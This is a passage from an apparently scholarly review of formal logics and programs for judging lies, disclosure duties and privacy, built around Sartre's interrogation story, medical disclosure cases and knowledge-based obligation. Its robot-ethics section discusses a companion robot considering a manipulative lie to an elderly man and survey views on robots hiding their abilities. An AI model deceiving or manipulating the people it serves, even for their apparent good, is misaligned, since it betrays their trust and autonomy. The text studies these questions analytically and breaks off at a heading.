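|---|---|---|
| Deontologism | the speaker says something he does not believe, or expects his answer to enable a killing | speaker's |
| Desert-based principialism | the speaker expects his answer to enable a killing, or says something he does not believe to someone who isn't a murderer | speaker's |
| Outcome-based principialism | the speaker expects his answer to enable a killing, or says something he does not believe when honesty would have turned out no worse | speaker's |
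| Expected consequentialism | another decision has a higher total | speaker's |
| Actual consequentialism | another decision has a higher total | environment's |

Once a program has worked out a decision's consequences, it can run the first two tests on that decision alone. The other three compare the decision with what else the speaker could have done.

In 2007 there was only one rule for Constant, which was worded in terms of whether the hearer deserved the truth but determined this by consequences. *Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and Ganascia, 2025), an earlier version of the present framework, had two rules, but the outcome-based one also required that the hearer not deserve the truth. The 2026 version separates desert from outcomes, which is an improvement because whether the hearer has a right to the truth and whether the truth would do harm are different questions.

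The deontological test is stricter than Kant's own position. Kant defended the duty of honesty even towards a murderer asking where his intended victim is. Icard and colleagues add a duty not to enable a killing, to show how the two duties conflict. Ibbieta may tell the Falangists what he believes if he has only the duty of honesty, but he may not name any place if he has both.

Some Kant scholars would object to any encoding of this kind. Philosophy Talk's *Kant on Lying to Robots, Part II* describes how three of them responded to a puzzle about lying. All three implied that the writer had misread the theory, and two of them, Eric Wilson and Allen Wood, told him that the theory isn't a formula for working out what is right or wrong to do. The program shows what follows from two rules that Kant might have accepted, but it isn't a model of his ethics.

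### What each answer costs

The consequentialist tests need numbers. In the example, a killing counts as −4 and a harm as −3, and a decision's total is the sum over its consequences. Icard and colleagues print no rules for the harms that follow silence, an answer the Falangists don't believe, or a failed escape. If silence and an unbelieved answer each lead to one harm, the totals are:

| Decision | Expected total | Actual total |
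|---|---|---|
| Name the family's house | −4: Gris dies | −3: the Falangists find nobody and harm Ibbieta |
| Name the cemetery | −3: they find nobody and harm Ibbieta | −4: Gris dies |
| Name Madrid and stay | −3: they find nobody and harm Ibbieta | −3: they don't believe him and harm him |
| Name Madrid and escape | 0: they leave and he gets away | −3, or −6 if a failed escape adds a second harm |
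| Stay silent | −3: they harm Ibbieta | −3: they harm Ibbieta |

The honest answer is to name the house. This would in fact have saved Gris, because he isn't there. The Falangists would still have harmed Ibbieta, and the program would have recorded the reason as `uncoveredLie`, even though he had told them what he believed.

The totals and the two duties give these verdicts on complete decisions:

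| Decision | Deontologism | Desert-based principialism | Outcome-based principialism | Expected consequentialism | Actual consequentialism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House | no | no | no | no | yes |
| Cemetery | no | yes | yes | no | no |
| Madrid, stay | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Madrid, escape | no | yes | yes | yes | only if the total is −3 |
| Silence | yes | yes | yes | no | yes |

The verdicts on the lies match those Icard and colleagues report from their program, and the rest follow from their rules. Their paper also has a table that judges each kind of utterance by itself, and it differs from the program in two ways. First, the table has deontologism forbidding all four kinds of utterance, so Ibbieta can't avoid doing wrong, but only because it leaves out silence, which breaks neither duty. Second, it has expected consequentialism permitting both lies, which tie at −3 if Ibbieta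 can't escape. Once escape is possible, naming Madrid and then escaping is the only decision with a total of 0, so the cemetery lie becomes impermissible. Icard and colleagues explain that the table assumes no better alternative is available, so the two sets of verdicts are consistent. But someone who read only the table would wrongly conclude that expected consequentialism permits the cemetery lie, which is the lie the story is about.

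Actual consequentialism also permits silence and the honest answer, although the paper's summary mentions only that it accepts Madrid and rejects the cemetery. By the same arithmetic, both reach −3, as Madrid does, and no option does better. The plan Ibbieta thought best turns out to be no better than saying nothing, and possibly worse.

The outcome-based version permits the cemetery lie by one point, because Ibbieta expects −3 from lying and −4 from honesty. In Sartre's story, the interrogators offer Ibbieta his own life in exchange for Gris's, so the "harm" he faces for lying is death. If that harm also counted as −4, lying would no longer be better than honesty, and the theory would forbid the lie. The verdict therefore depends on a number the programmer chose, though this doesn't make the rule wrong.

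Kant's argument about responsibility is also missing. He held liars, but not people who tell the truth, responsible for the harm that follows. Icard and colleagues say that the cemetery lie illustrates this argument, and actual consequentialism rejects the lie because Gris dies. However, it would also reject an honest statement that led to his death. To express Kant's view, a program would need a rule under which the speaker is to blame for a bad outcome only if the statement was dishonest.

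### Changing one fact at a time

Icard and colleagues vary the story twice without changing any rules. In the first variant, the Falangists really would find Madrid credible. The programmer adds this fact to the environment's list, which already includes it on Ibbieta's side. The Falangists now leave for Madrid, he escapes, and both men survive.

In this variant, the speaker's beliefs about his audience become true, which raises the actual total for Madrid with escape to 0. Actual consequentialism, which previously had several decisions tied at −3, now permits only this one. According to the paper, the change separates the two lies under *expected* consequentialism, because only the Madrid lie is expected to save both men. It can't have that effect, because Ibbieta's list is the same as before, so every expected total is too, and expected consequentialism had already chosen Madrid with escape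 in the original story.

In the second variant, the questioner is a good friend of Ibbieta's who is not a murderer by nature but has a private motive to kill Gris. Ibbieta says that Gris is in the cemetery. The programmer deletes the fact `murderer(q)` but keeps the rules under which Gris dies if he is found. Desert-based principialism now forbids the lie, because the friend has not forfeited the right to the truth. Outcome-based principialism still permits it, because telling the truth would have a worse outcome. Deontologism forbids it as before.

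The two versions of principialism give different verdicts here, but partly because of how the programmer encoded who deserves the truth. When Icard and colleagues first state the exception, they say that a person may not deserve the truth "in cases of murderous intent or maleficence". A friend who wants to kill Gris has murderous intent, but the code misses this because it checks the friend's character instead of what he intends to do. Constant's original example doesn't depend on the questioner's character either, because the man at the door loses his right to the truth by looking for his victim. A cleaner test of the difference would use an innocent questioner who deserves the truth but whose knowledge would accidentally lead to a death.

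### How much one story can confirm

Icard and colleagues say that the program validates their formalism because it classifies both lies the way they intended and its verdicts are consistent with established ethical analyses of lying. The classifications show that the code works as they intended. The consistency with ethical analyses is weak evidence, because they wrote the rules with this story in mind and the five tests disagree with one another, so at least one will match almost any view of Ibbieta.

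The 2025 version used the same plot and the same names for the theories, but two of its verdicts on the lies were different. Outcome-based principialism rejected the cemetery lie, which it now permits. Actual consequentialism rejected the Madrid lie because it added up the consequences of both lies, whereas it now evaluates each reply separately. Expected consequentialism rejected the cemetery lie in both versions, but the reason given in 2025 was Gris's death, which Ibbieta did not expect. The new reasoning is better, but the plot alone did not settle the verdicts, since Icard and colleagues had presented the earlier ones as sensible too.

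A stronger test would use many cases, with verdicts from people who did not help write the rules. *An Explorative Comparison of Blame Attributions to Companion Robots* (Wächter and Lindner, 2018) provides a suitable case. A robot named Jonas has to get an elderly man, Mr Smith, to exercise and eat well because of his weak heart. Nothing has worked, so Jonas considers falsely telling him that it will be sent to the junkyard if it fails. The study's participants read that this lie would misuse Mr Smith's trust.

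In the 2026 framework, deontologism and desert-based principialism would forbid the lie, because Jonas doesn't believe it and Mr Smith isn't a murderer. Expected consequentialism and outcome-based principialism would permit it if better health counted as a benefit and nothing else changed. Wächter and Lindner had 30 students discuss this and three other dilemmas with a robotic head and rate how much blame the robots deserved. Across several of the dilemmas, students blamed the robots most for utilitarian decisions, most clearly in the everyday ones. With so few participants, this is only a first indication, but it suggests that testing only life-or-death cases would overstate how acceptable most people find consequentialist rules.

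People also don't fit neatly into the theories. *Discussions About Lying With An Ethical Reasoning Robot* (Lindner, Wächter and Bentzen, 2017), an earlier study with the same robot, found that participants who leaned towards utilitarian judgements argued both for and against lying, as did those who leaned towards deontological ones.

A survey led by Andres Rosero of George Mason University raises a different difficulty. According to Cyprus Mail's *If robots could lie would we be okay with it* (2024), 58 per cent of respondents thought a robot's lie about something other than itself was justified. On average, they disapproved of a robot that hid an ability or pretended to have one. The framework has no rule that treats statements about oneself differently, so it could reproduce this pattern only if such lies had worse consequences. Public opinion doesn't settle what is right, but a mismatch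 like this would mean either that the framework lacks a rule or that it departs from most people's view for reasons that should be stated.

### What the simple design leaves out

Icard and colleagues deliberately keep the framework minimal. They want a structure for comparing moral theories that others can reuse, and they don't claim to formalise each theory completely. Judging one speaker against two plain lists also makes the totals easy to compute and the verdicts easy to trace. This simplification seems reasonable for Ibbieta's story, where everything depends on where one man is hiding.

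The closed-world assumption causes the most trouble when the speaker is unsure. It turns his ignorance into disbelief, which distorts the moral verdicts as well as ruling out bullshit. Suppose Ibbieta has no idea where Gris is and names the cemetery at random. His list has no location for Gris, so the program predicts that the Falangists will find nobody wherever they look. The guess therefore counts as no risk to Gris, although it could lead them to him. The outcome-based exception can't apply either, because it compares the lie with the location the speaker believes in, and Ibbieta has no such belief. The theory therefore forbids him to guess when he is ignorant but permits the same words when he knows he is lying. Ganascia had sketched a better answer in 2007, which was that someone who doesn't know where the friend is has no obligation to lie and should say what he knows and no more.

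What the framework calls expected utility is the total in the one world Ibbieta believes in, not an average over the worlds he considers possible. But he could have a definite opinion and still have doubts. Suppose he is 80 per cent sure that Gris is at the house and gives the cemetery and Madrid 10 per cent each. The expected total for naming the cemetery is then 0.1 × (−4) + 0.9 × (−3) = −3.1, slightly worse than the −3 for silence. A model with probabilities would count the risk of sending the Falangists to a place where Gris might be hiding, even before the outcome was known.

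The framework represents the hearer only through `credible`, a fact that the programmer enters for each possible answer. If the Falangists expected Ibbieta to lie, they might search everywhere except the place he named, and the programmer would have to work this out and write new rules. The framework also treats every `inform` as a completed assertion, even if the hearer doesn't believe it. *An ACL for companion agents that can choose (not) to lie* proposes a communication language for artificial agents and instead distinguishes between uttering words to achieve something and succeeding in performing the speech act, since an attempt can fail for many reasons.

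The framework also does not represent the intention to deceive, and Icard and colleagues say that they use the mismatch between belief and content as a substitute. This works better than BIC for the student who denies cheating to a dean who knows the truth. He counts as dishonest here, whereas BIC had no label for him. But a comedian telling a made-up story also counts as dishonest, so deontologism would forbid the joke. The substitute also misses half-truths. The host truthfully says that he saw his friend at the market an hour ago, hoping that the murderer will draw the wrong conclusion. The framework does not represent this hope and classifies the statement as an objective truth, which no duty of honesty forbids.

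The model also derives motives from expected results. The paper's table describes the motive behind an honest answer as maleficent because the speaker expects it to lead to a killing. Ibbieta would therefore have the same motive whether he told the truth out of duty or because he wanted Gris dead. The doctrine of double effect, which the 2017 framework could apply to medical treatments, depends on distinguishing such motives.

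### Whether a false belief is a harm in itself

So far, a lie has counted as harmful only if it leads to killings or injuries. Icard and colleagues note that this follows from hedonism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves. They contrast it with pluralist views such as G. E. Moore's, on which knowledge is valuable in itself, so a lie does some harm just through its effect on people's beliefs. To represent this harm, a programmer would have to add false beliefs to the list of possible consequences. Icard and colleagues leave them out because they consider the harm negligible when lives are at stake.

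The numbers in the example allow a check on "negligible". Let d be the cost of one false belief, and assume that the hearer acquires it when an answer is credible and false:

| Decision | Expected total | Actual total |
|---|---|---|
| House | −4 | −3 − d |
| Cemetery | −3 − d | −4 |
| Madrid, stay | −3 − d | −3 |
| Madrid, escape | −d | −3 or −6 |
| Silence | −3 | −3 |

Naming Madrid and escaping remains the best plan by expected total as long as d is below 3. But outcome-based principialism excuses the cemetery lie only if −3 − d is higher than −4, so d, the disvalue of a false belief, must be less than 1, a quarter of the disvalue of a killing. A value that low is easy to accept for one interrogator's belief about one hiding place. If every soldier who heard the answer counted separately, though, even a small d could change the verdict.

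The actual totals show that a penalty for false beliefs can fall on an honest answer and miss a lie. With the penalty included, the honest answer does worse than silence, because it would have left the Falangists with a false belief. The Madrid lie incurs no penalty because they don't believe it, and the cemetery lie incurs none because it happens to be true. However high d is, a programmer who wants to penalise dishonesty itself needs a rule about the speaker, like the deontological one.

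The case for counting false beliefs as harms is stronger when nobody's life is in danger. Suppose Mr Smith believes the story about the junkyard, exercises, becomes healthier and never finds out the truth. If the story didn't upset him, a hedonist would find no harm to weigh against the benefit. Many people would still think that something bad has happened to him, because he now bases part of his life on a falsehood. Counting his false belief as a harm explains this judgement, and expected consequentialism could then forbid the lie when the health benefit is small.

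But suppose Jonas had sincerely believed an outdated notice that said it would be scrapped. Mr Smith would end up with the same false belief and the same exercise routine, so he would be harmed just as much, yet it would be odd to say that Jonas had misused his trust. At least part of what is wrong with the lie must therefore be how Jonas treated him, and adding d to the total doesn't capture that part. Many false beliefs also seem too trivial to justify any deduction from the total, such as a mistaken belief about the number of tiles on one's roof.

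Philosophers similarly disagree about whether lying is worse than misleading people with true statements. According to *Is lying prima facie morally wrong?* (University of Barcelona, 2025), Bernard Williams and Jennifer Saul argue that it isn't necessarily worse, mainly because the effects can be equally bad. Emanuel Viebahn replies that liars take on commitments and a responsibility that people who merely mislead do not, though he thinks the norms behind these commitments are essentially non-moral. In line with Williams and Saul, a program that counts false beliefs would give the host's half-truth about the market the same penalty as a lie that left the murderer with the same false belief. The 2026 framework cannot currently do this.

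Some of the damage may come only from many lies together. Alegría Polo (2025), in *The Liar, the Joker, and the Killer*, explores how seemingly harmless remarks, including white lies, can add up to a harm that no single speaker intended. Ganascia's Kantian program addresses this crudely by working out what would happen to trust if everyone adopted the speaker's maxim. The 2026 framework counts only the consequences of one person's decision, so if a thousand robots each told a patient the junkyard story, it would assess each case separately and find none of them wrong.

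The judgement also depends on whose false beliefs count. If knowledge is valuable whoever has it, deceiving a murderer does some harm, even though saving his victim easily outweighs it. Constant would presumably say that the murderer has lost nothing he was entitled to. A programmer could set d to zero for murderers, but that would build into the utilities the same judgement about desert that principialism includes as an explicit rule.

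## When an agent must tell, may tell or must keep silent

Ibbieta could stay silent without breaking either of the duties that Icard and colleagues encoded, because both only forbid things. Many duties about information require somebody to speak. A nurse who learns of a patient's allergy must tell the doctor but must not tell the patient's employer. Deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, can express such duties once it has an operator for knowledge. In its notation, O p means "it ought to be the case that p", P p means "it is permissible that p" and F p means "it is forbidden that p".

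### Duties that begin with knowledge

*The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation* (Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan, 2006) describes a doctor named Uma whose neighbour is ill. Uma doesn't know this, so she has no obligation to treat him yet. In a second example, which Kwong (2010) recounts in lecture slides on the paper, the neighbour's daughter Ann tells Uma that he is ill. Uma now has an obligation to treat him, or perhaps to call an ambulance or a specialist. The neighbour is just as ill in both examples, and only Uma's knowledge differs.

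The model behind these examples gives each possible history a number for how good it is for society. Roughly, an agent has an obligation to act when it knows that the best histories are those in which it acts. Anyone who knows about the illness and could tell Uma therefore controls whether she has a duty. If society's aim is that sick people get treatment, her ignorance gives the patient, or somebody like Ann, a secondary obligation to inform her. The problem of culpable ignorance also arises again here, since a doctor can reduce her duties by unplugging her phone to avoid hearing about sick neighbours.

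Agents often have to act on beliefs that fall short of knowledge. Pacuit and colleagues therefore define a *default* obligation, which an agent has if, as far as it knows, it ought to act. They apply this to the murder of Kitty Genovese in New York in 1964, when, on the familiar account, 38 neighbours watched from their windows and did nothing. They argue that the neighbours had an obligation as a group to protect her, but that no single neighbour had even a default obligation, and they attribute the inaction to this rather than to indifference. This can happen if each neighbour assumes somebody else has already phoned the police, so that another call would add nothing. In that case, a shout of "nobody has called yet" would have given every listener a duty to act. Later research found that the newspaper story of 38 passive witnesses was badly exaggerated, so the case is more useful as a thought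 experiment than as history.

In the original logic, Ann's message is one of the events in a history, and Uma's obligations can differ before and after it. In *How Knowledge Triggers Obligation*, Grossi and colleagues (2021) added an operator for this change to a related logic, so formulas can express which obligations a piece of news creates or removes. They also use it to distinguish prima facie obligations, which other considerations can outweigh, from obligations that hold all things considered.

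### The colleague who knows about the allergy

Deontic Action Model Logic, the system that Cignarale applied to the trapped miners, can calculate whether somebody ought to pass on what they know. Every possible world has a value, and an event model U lists the actions open to one agent at a given moment. After the product update, agent i compares the actions by their average value, as the rescuers did. Its obligations follow from this rule:

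```
O_i(U, α | φ)  is true when:
    agent i can do α, and φ is true afterwards;
    no other action in U has a higher average value for i.
```

Cignarale reads the formula as "agent i ought to do α under condition φ". But φ only has to be true after i has done α, and it doesn't affect which worlds are averaged, so it works less like an ordinary "if" than the notation suggests.

In the hospital example, a patient can take one of two drugs. Drug d works almost every time, unless the patient is allergic to it, in which case it does nothing. Drug d′ works 40 per cent of the time for everybody. Alice decides which drug to give. The patient is allergic to d, which Alice doesn't know but her colleague Bethany does. The value of each world is the success rate of the treatment:

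| | Patient allergic to d | Patient not allergic |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gives d | 0 | 100 |
| Alice gives d′ | 40 | 40 |

Bethany chooses first. She can inform Alice (written δ) or do nothing (γ). Alice then gives d (α) or d′ (β). The logic calculates these expected values:

| Sequence | For Alice | For Bethany |
|---|---|---|
| Bethany informs, Alice gives d | 0 | 0 |
| Bethany informs, Alice gives d′ | 40 | 40 |
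| Bethany does nothing, Alice gives d | 50 | 0 |
| Bethany does nothing, Alice gives d′ | 40 | 40 |

The 50 is the average of 0 and 100, because without Bethany's help Alice treats an allergy and no allergy as equally likely. She therefore ought to give d, the drug that will fail. If Bethany informs her, she compares 0 with 40 and ought to give d′. Alice does what she ought to do in both cases, so the treatment fails because of Bethany's silence.

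Equal weights are a crude assumption, and Cignarale leaves probabilities for later work. More realistic weights would usually strengthen the case for speaking. If Alice thought that one patient in ten was allergic, drug d would have an expected value of 90 for her. It would remain the better choice until she thought an allergy more than 60 per cent likely, and she is unlikely to think so unless somebody tells her about the allergy.

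Cignarale expresses Bethany's duty by nesting one obligation inside another, with A for "the patient is allergic":

```
O_b(U, δ | O_a(U′, β | K_a A))
```

This means Bethany ought to inform Alice, on the condition that Alice then ought to give d′ and knows about the allergy. The same formula with γ in place of δ is false, because Alice doesn't learn about the allergy if Bethany stays silent.

The formula gets the right answer mainly because the condition K_a A stipulates that Alice should end up knowing A. When Bethany evaluates only her own choice, she doesn't know which drug Alice will give, so she averages 0 and 40 and gets 20 whether she speaks or not. The logic counts tied actions as equally obligatory, so without the condition Bethany would have an obligation to inform Alice and another to do nothing. It would be better for Bethany to predict what Alice will do. Alice will give d if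 Bethany is silent and d′ if Bethany speaks, so Bethany's choice is between 0 and 40. Cignarale notes that the final model resembles a game tree, in which this kind of prediction is routine, but does not develop the connection.

This logic assigns values to worlds, and the update doesn't change those values, so the total doesn't depend on who has learned what. The outcome would be worth 40 whether Bethany told Alice about the allergy in private or announced it over the hospital loudspeaker. To count the loss of privacy, a programmer would have to add it as a separate fact with its own value.

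### If the guard ought to know, should there be a robbery?

Another natural way to state Bethany's duty is to say that Alice ought to know about the allergy. In standard deontic logic this has an absurd consequence, which Lennart Åqvist pointed out in 1967. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation* presents it with a bank guard named Jones. Let r be "there is a robbery at the bank":

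```
1.  O K_j r            Jones ought to know that there is a robbery
2.  K_j r → r          whatever Jones knows is true
3.  O K_j r → O r      from 2, because obligation extends to consequences
4.  O r                there ought to be a robbery
```

Step 3 uses a rule of standard deontic logic, in which "it ought to be that p" means that p is true in every ideal world, where everything is as it should be. If Jones knows about the robbery in every ideal world, then every ideal world contains a robbery. By the same argument, if Alice ought to know that her patient is allergic, the patient ought to be allergic.

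Hulstijn proposed a repair in 2008 that replaces knowing *that* with knowing *whether*:

```
O (K_j r ∨ K_j ¬r)
```

This implies only that there ought to be a robbery or no robbery, which is trivially true. In an ideal world there is no robbery and Jones knows that there is none. In the actual world there is one, and he can fulfil the duty only by knowing about it, since nobody can know something false. *Understanding Privacy By Formalizing It* (Markovich, Pedersen and Slavkovik, 2026) uses the same approach for a right to transparency. Under this right, whoever runs a computer system has a duty to its users to let them know whether anyone has access to their information.

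Dong (2024), in *Permissible Knowledge Pooling*, defines "a ought to know φ" as a conditional: if a knows that φ is false, then a knows that it has no permissible way of getting its knowledge. This avoids the paradox, as Dong says, but it also implies that every agent ought to know every truth. Nobody can know that a true statement is false, so for any true φ the "if" part is false, which makes the conditional true. By this definition Jones ought to know about the robbery, but he also ought to know how many coins each customer is carrying.

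A third way to avoid the paradox is to attach obligations to actions instead of statements, as Cignarale does. In Cignarale's logic, the conclusion corresponding to step 4 is harmless: Bethany ought to inform Alice under the condition that the patient is allergic. However, the obligation operator has to apply to the action itself. "Bethany ought to see to it that Alice knows about the allergy" still leads to the paradox in standard deontic logic, because if Bethany succeeds, Alice knows about the allergy, which implies that the patient is allergic.

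### Privacy rules for software agents

Bethany has every reason to tell Alice and none to keep quiet. Organisations that handle personal data usually have reasons of both kinds. Wiegel (2007), in *SophoLab*, built software agents that follow rules about disclosure, using a framework from 2002 by van den Hoven and Lokhorst called deontic epistemic action logic, or DEAL. It combines O with K and with the operator STIT, "sees to it that". Two of Wiegel's rules concern a physician y, a patient x, any fact A(x) about the patient's health and any person z:

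```
Physician(y, x)                  →  O [y STIT: K_x A(x)]
Physician(y, x) ∧ ¬Consent(x)    →  F [y STIT: K_z A(x)]
```

The rules should mean that physicians must inform patients of any fact about their health and may not tell anyone else without the patient's consent. But the upper formula doesn't require A(x) to be true or the physician to know it, so physicians would have to inform patients of illnesses the patients don't have. In the lower formula, z can be anyone, including the patient, so without the patient's consent a physician may not tell the patient what the upper rule requires. Adding K_y A(x) to the upper rule and z ≠ x to the lower one would fix these faults. The upper rule would still be open to Åqvist's paradox, because a duty to tell a patient about a tumour would imply that the patient ought to have one.

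Wiegel adds the idea of a sphere, taken from the political philosopher Michael Walzer. Each item of data has a label for the setting in which somebody provided it, and each request for data includes its intended use. What a patient tells a physician belongs to the medical sphere, and an insurer may not use it without explicit consent. A table of roles lists who may provide, use or release each kind of data.

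The design also turns each body of information into a software agent that handles requests for access and notifies people who have a right to hear of changes. Wiegel argues that this makes people's rights more likely to be respected, because a human administrator has other interests and may forget. He considers the objection that such a system would be too mechanical, since it is sometimes kinder not to tell someone everything, or to tell a white lie. He answers that programmers could include these exceptions if ethicists described them precisely enough, and that being somewhat too strict may do less harm than the lies people tell for someone else's supposed good.

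In the software, an obligation is a plan that runs when a particular event occurs and certain conditions hold. For example, a rise in a patient's blood sugar above a threshold triggers a plan to inform the patient. Agents in the basic version can't ignore an obligation, and Wiegel concedes that this removes some of the most interesting moral questions. In an extended version, several plans can respond to the same event, and a higher-level plan picks one using their listed order, an explicit ranking or further reasoning.

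Wiegel tested the system on applications for life insurance and found that it could represent all the rights and obligations he needed. The conditions on each plan were simple, usually with one to four variables, but he found it hard to track how the plans interacted, even with software to help. One proposition he defended with the thesis is that combinations of modal logics are excellent for modelling moral behaviour but of little use for implementing it. His own program fits this description, since it doesn't derive anything in DEAL and a programmer has translated each formula into ordinary code. The program also doesn't distinguish knowledge from belief, so it treats a physician who passes on a mistaken diagnosis the same as one who passes on a correct one.

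### When harmless facts reveal a secret

A label on each item of data controls who receives it but not what they can work out from it. Suppose a hospital must keep secret that a patient has a certain illness (s), and a nurse mentions that the patient takes a certain drug (x). Doctors prescribe the drug only for that illness. A clerk who knows this at first considers three worlds possible: s and x, s without x, and neither. Hearing x leaves only the first, so the clerk learns the secret. A visitor who doesn't know what the drug is for also considers x without s possible, so hearing x leaves the visitor unsure.

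The nurse may therefore say the same sentence to the visitor but not to the clerk. Logics of permitted announcements capture this by judging a message by the knowledge it produces. In the simplest case, with [x!] for "after the truthful announcement that x" and c for the hearer, the test is:

```
announcing x to c is permissible if   [x!] ¬K_c s
```

Dong attributes this approach to work on privacy policies by Aucher and colleagues, and finds it in later logics by Balbiani and Seban, by van Ditmarsch and Seban, and by Li and colleagues. Aucher's group also covered the opposite kind of rule, which makes some messages obligatory. The test is reliable only if the speaker has an accurate idea of what the hearer knows. A nurse who doesn't realise what the clerk knows will think the sentence harmless.

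Dong's own logic deals with secrets that somebody can uncover by combining information from several sources. A company runs two servers. Server a links people to user IDs, and server b links user IDs to the websites they visit. The company may sell a customer access to either server, but in Dong's example EU data protection law forbids selling access to both, because the customer could then work out which websites a named person visits. For instance, let p be "this visitor is Maria", q be "this visitor has ID 4817" and r be "this visitor uses the gambling site". Server a knows p → q, server b knows q → r, and the customer must not come to know p → r.

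A customer who knows nothing considers all eight combinations of p, q and r possible. The secret is false in only two of them, both with p true and r false, and the customer learns it when both are gone:

| World where the secret is false | After server a shares | After server b shares | After both share |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and q true, r false | remains | gone | gone |
| p true, q and r false | gone | remains | gone |

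Dong writes [a ▷ c] for "after a shares what it knows with c". A programmer marks some of the links between worlds as permissible, and a may share with c, written P(a ▷ c), if c still has at least one of these links afterwards. In the example, the marked links lead to worlds where the secret is false. Permission to share therefore depends on what the customer has already heard. Each server may share with the customer at the start, but once one has done so, the other may not.

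In Dong's logic, an agent can be permitted to share information with one recipient but not with another who has the same knowledge. This seems right, since a nurse and a journalist might know the same things about a patient, and only the nurse may learn the diagnosis. Dong also proves that if b may tell c what b knows after hearing from a, then a may tell c directly, so sending an impermissible disclosure through a go-between does not make it permissible.

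However, the logic can't express that the customer is permitted to know one fact but not another when it knows both. If at least one link is marked, everything the customer knows is permissible, and otherwise none of it is. So after buying access to both servers, the customer is no longer permitted to know even the connection between names and IDs, which was permissible after the first purchase.

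The example also relies on one company owning both servers. If two companies owned them, the second might not know what the customer had already bought and could reveal the secret without knowing it was doing anything wrong, much as Uma fails to treat a neighbour she doesn't know is ill. To prevent this, somebody would have to tell the second company about the first sale, or the rule would have to require companies to ask before they sell.

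### Privacy as a set of rights

So far, "secret" has meant a fact that certain people must not learn. Most definitions of privacy also give the person the fact is about some control over who learns it. Markovich and colleagues contrast two definitions. Warren and Brandeis described a "right to be let alone" in 1890, which Markovich and colleagues read as a ban on access. Under Alan Westin's 1967 definition, people decide for themselves who learns what about them. Markovich and colleagues want a language precise enough to show where the definitions differ, and they don't pick one themselves.

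Their language has a directed obligation, O_{b→a}, which is a duty that b has *towards* a. E_a means that a sees to it that something is the case, and ◇ means that something is possible. Putting ◇ in front of K_b φ weakens "b knows φ" to "b has access to φ". For example, a hospital that leaves a patient's file open on a public computer has made it accessible even if nobody has read it.

The legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld noticed that lawyers use the word "right" for several different things. Markovich and colleagues apply his four types to information φ about a person a:

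| Type of right | Meaning | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Claim-right | company c owes it to a to let her close off b's access to φ | O_{c→a} E_c ◇E_a ¬◇K_b φ |
| Freedom | a has no duty to b to make φ accessible to b | ¬O_{a→b} E_a ◇K_b φ |
| Immunity | b can't impose such a duty on a | ¬◇E_b O_{a→b} E_a ◇K_b φ |
| Power | a can forbid b to make φ accessible to c | ◇E_a O_{b→a} ¬E_b ◇K_c φ |

The power is meant for situations where b's access is unavoidable. Someone who needs help washing can't hide the state of her body from her carer, but she can forbid the carer to tell others. A variant lets her forbid the carer to mention it even to her. This follows the philosopher Beate Rössler, who sees privacy as including a space free from unwanted scrutiny.

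The same types apply to a right to be told something. In Hungary, citizens have a right to know what assets their politicians have declared. Members of parliament have to publish their declarations, so citizens have a claim-right. Local representatives have to publish only if a citizen asks, so the citizen's right is a power. A program that recorded only that "citizens have a right to know" couldn't determine whether a local representative who had published nothing had broken a rule.

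Markovich and colleagues set context aside, although they acknowledge that it matters. A person may be happy to disclose her HIV status on a dating app without agreeing that employers and insurers may use it. Wiegel's spheres handle this case, but the formulas above do not. The rights also have no exceptions yet. Under the immunity in the table, a court cannot require a person to disclose her medical records to it, whereas in practice courts can do so for good enough reasons. Markovich and colleagues plan to make the rights defeasible, so that stronger considerations can override them.

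### A doctor, a patient and an insurer

One of Wiegel's insurance cases shows why exceptions are necessary. A client applies for life insurance and fills in a medical questionnaire. The insurer wants to know more about one answer, and she consents in writing to let it ask her doctor about that subject. The doctor then notices that another of her answers, on a subject the consent doesn't cover, is false. In Wiegel's table of roles, the doctor has obligations both to tell the truth and to protect the patient's privacy.

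Suppose the consent covers a knee operation, and the client has concealed a heart attack. If the obligation to tell the truth only forbids false statements, there is no conflict, because the doctor can answer truthfully about the knee and say nothing about the heart. A conflict arises if the doctor also has a duty to correct other people's false beliefs, a duty Wiegel mentions as a possibility. Let T be "the doctor tells the insurer about the heart attack". The duty to correct gives O T, and the duty of privacy gives O ¬T. Standard deontic logic rules out this combination as a contradiction.

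Directed obligations avoid the contradiction. With d for the doctor, i for the insurer and p for the patient, the two duties become:

```
O_{d→i} T   ∧   O_{d→p} ¬T
```

Both can be true, because the doctor owes them to different people. This describes the doctor's problem accurately but doesn't solve it. The logics contribute different things to a solution:

| Logic | What it can settle | What somebody must supply |
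|---|---|---|
| Pacuit and colleagues | the doctor can't claim to have no duty through ignorance | whether the best histories are those in which the doctor tells |
| Cignarale | whether telling has the highest expected value | a single set of values for doctor, patient and insurer, with a cost for the breach of confidence |
| Wiegel | the consent doesn't cover the heart attack | which of the doctor's two obligations ranks higher |
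| Dong | whether sharing would leave the insurer with impermissible knowledge | which links between worlds are permissible |
| Markovich and colleagues | who owes which duty to whom | which duty gives way |

Answer set programming offers a simple way to write down a priority once somebody has chosen it:

```
must_tell(D,Q,F) :- knows(D,F), misinformed(Q,F), not confidential(F,D,Q).
```

The doctor D must correct the questioner Q about the fact F unless F is confidential between D and the patient with respect to Q. A programmer could add an exception to confidentiality for cases such as a serious danger to other people, and D would then have to disclose F. Few people would treat an insurer's financial loss in the same way as a danger to life, but this moral judgement is not part of any of the logics.

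Even if privacy takes priority, the doctor has to be careful when answering questions about the knee. Saying truthfully that the surgeon postponed the operation "until the cardiologist agreed" stays within the patient's consent but reveals the heart attack almost as clearly as stating it directly. Refusing to comment can reveal it too. If doctors say "I can only discuss the knee" when a patient has something to hide, and otherwise confirm that the rest of the form is correct, the insurer can work out what the refusal means. The doctor can keep the secret only by giving the same reply about patients who have nothing to hide.

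## Planning with other agents' beliefs, and the cost of computing them

The doctor who wants to keep the heart attack secret has to work out, before answering, what the insurer would conclude from each possible reply. Most of the programs described so far judge an utterance someone else has supplied. An agent that chooses its own utterances has a harder job, because it must predict how each one will affect every hearer. It often has to look several steps ahead, since a remark that is harmless now may make a later one revealing.

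Epistemic planning is automated planning in which goals and action effects include what agents know or believe. A planning problem consists of a possible-worlds model of the starting situation, a set of actions and a goal. Each action is an event model, and the product update gives the model that results from the action. The goal is a formula such as K_b p ∧ ¬K_c p, "b knows p and c does not". A plan is a sequence of actions that the agent can carry out in order, ending in a model where the goal is true.

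### A three-step plan

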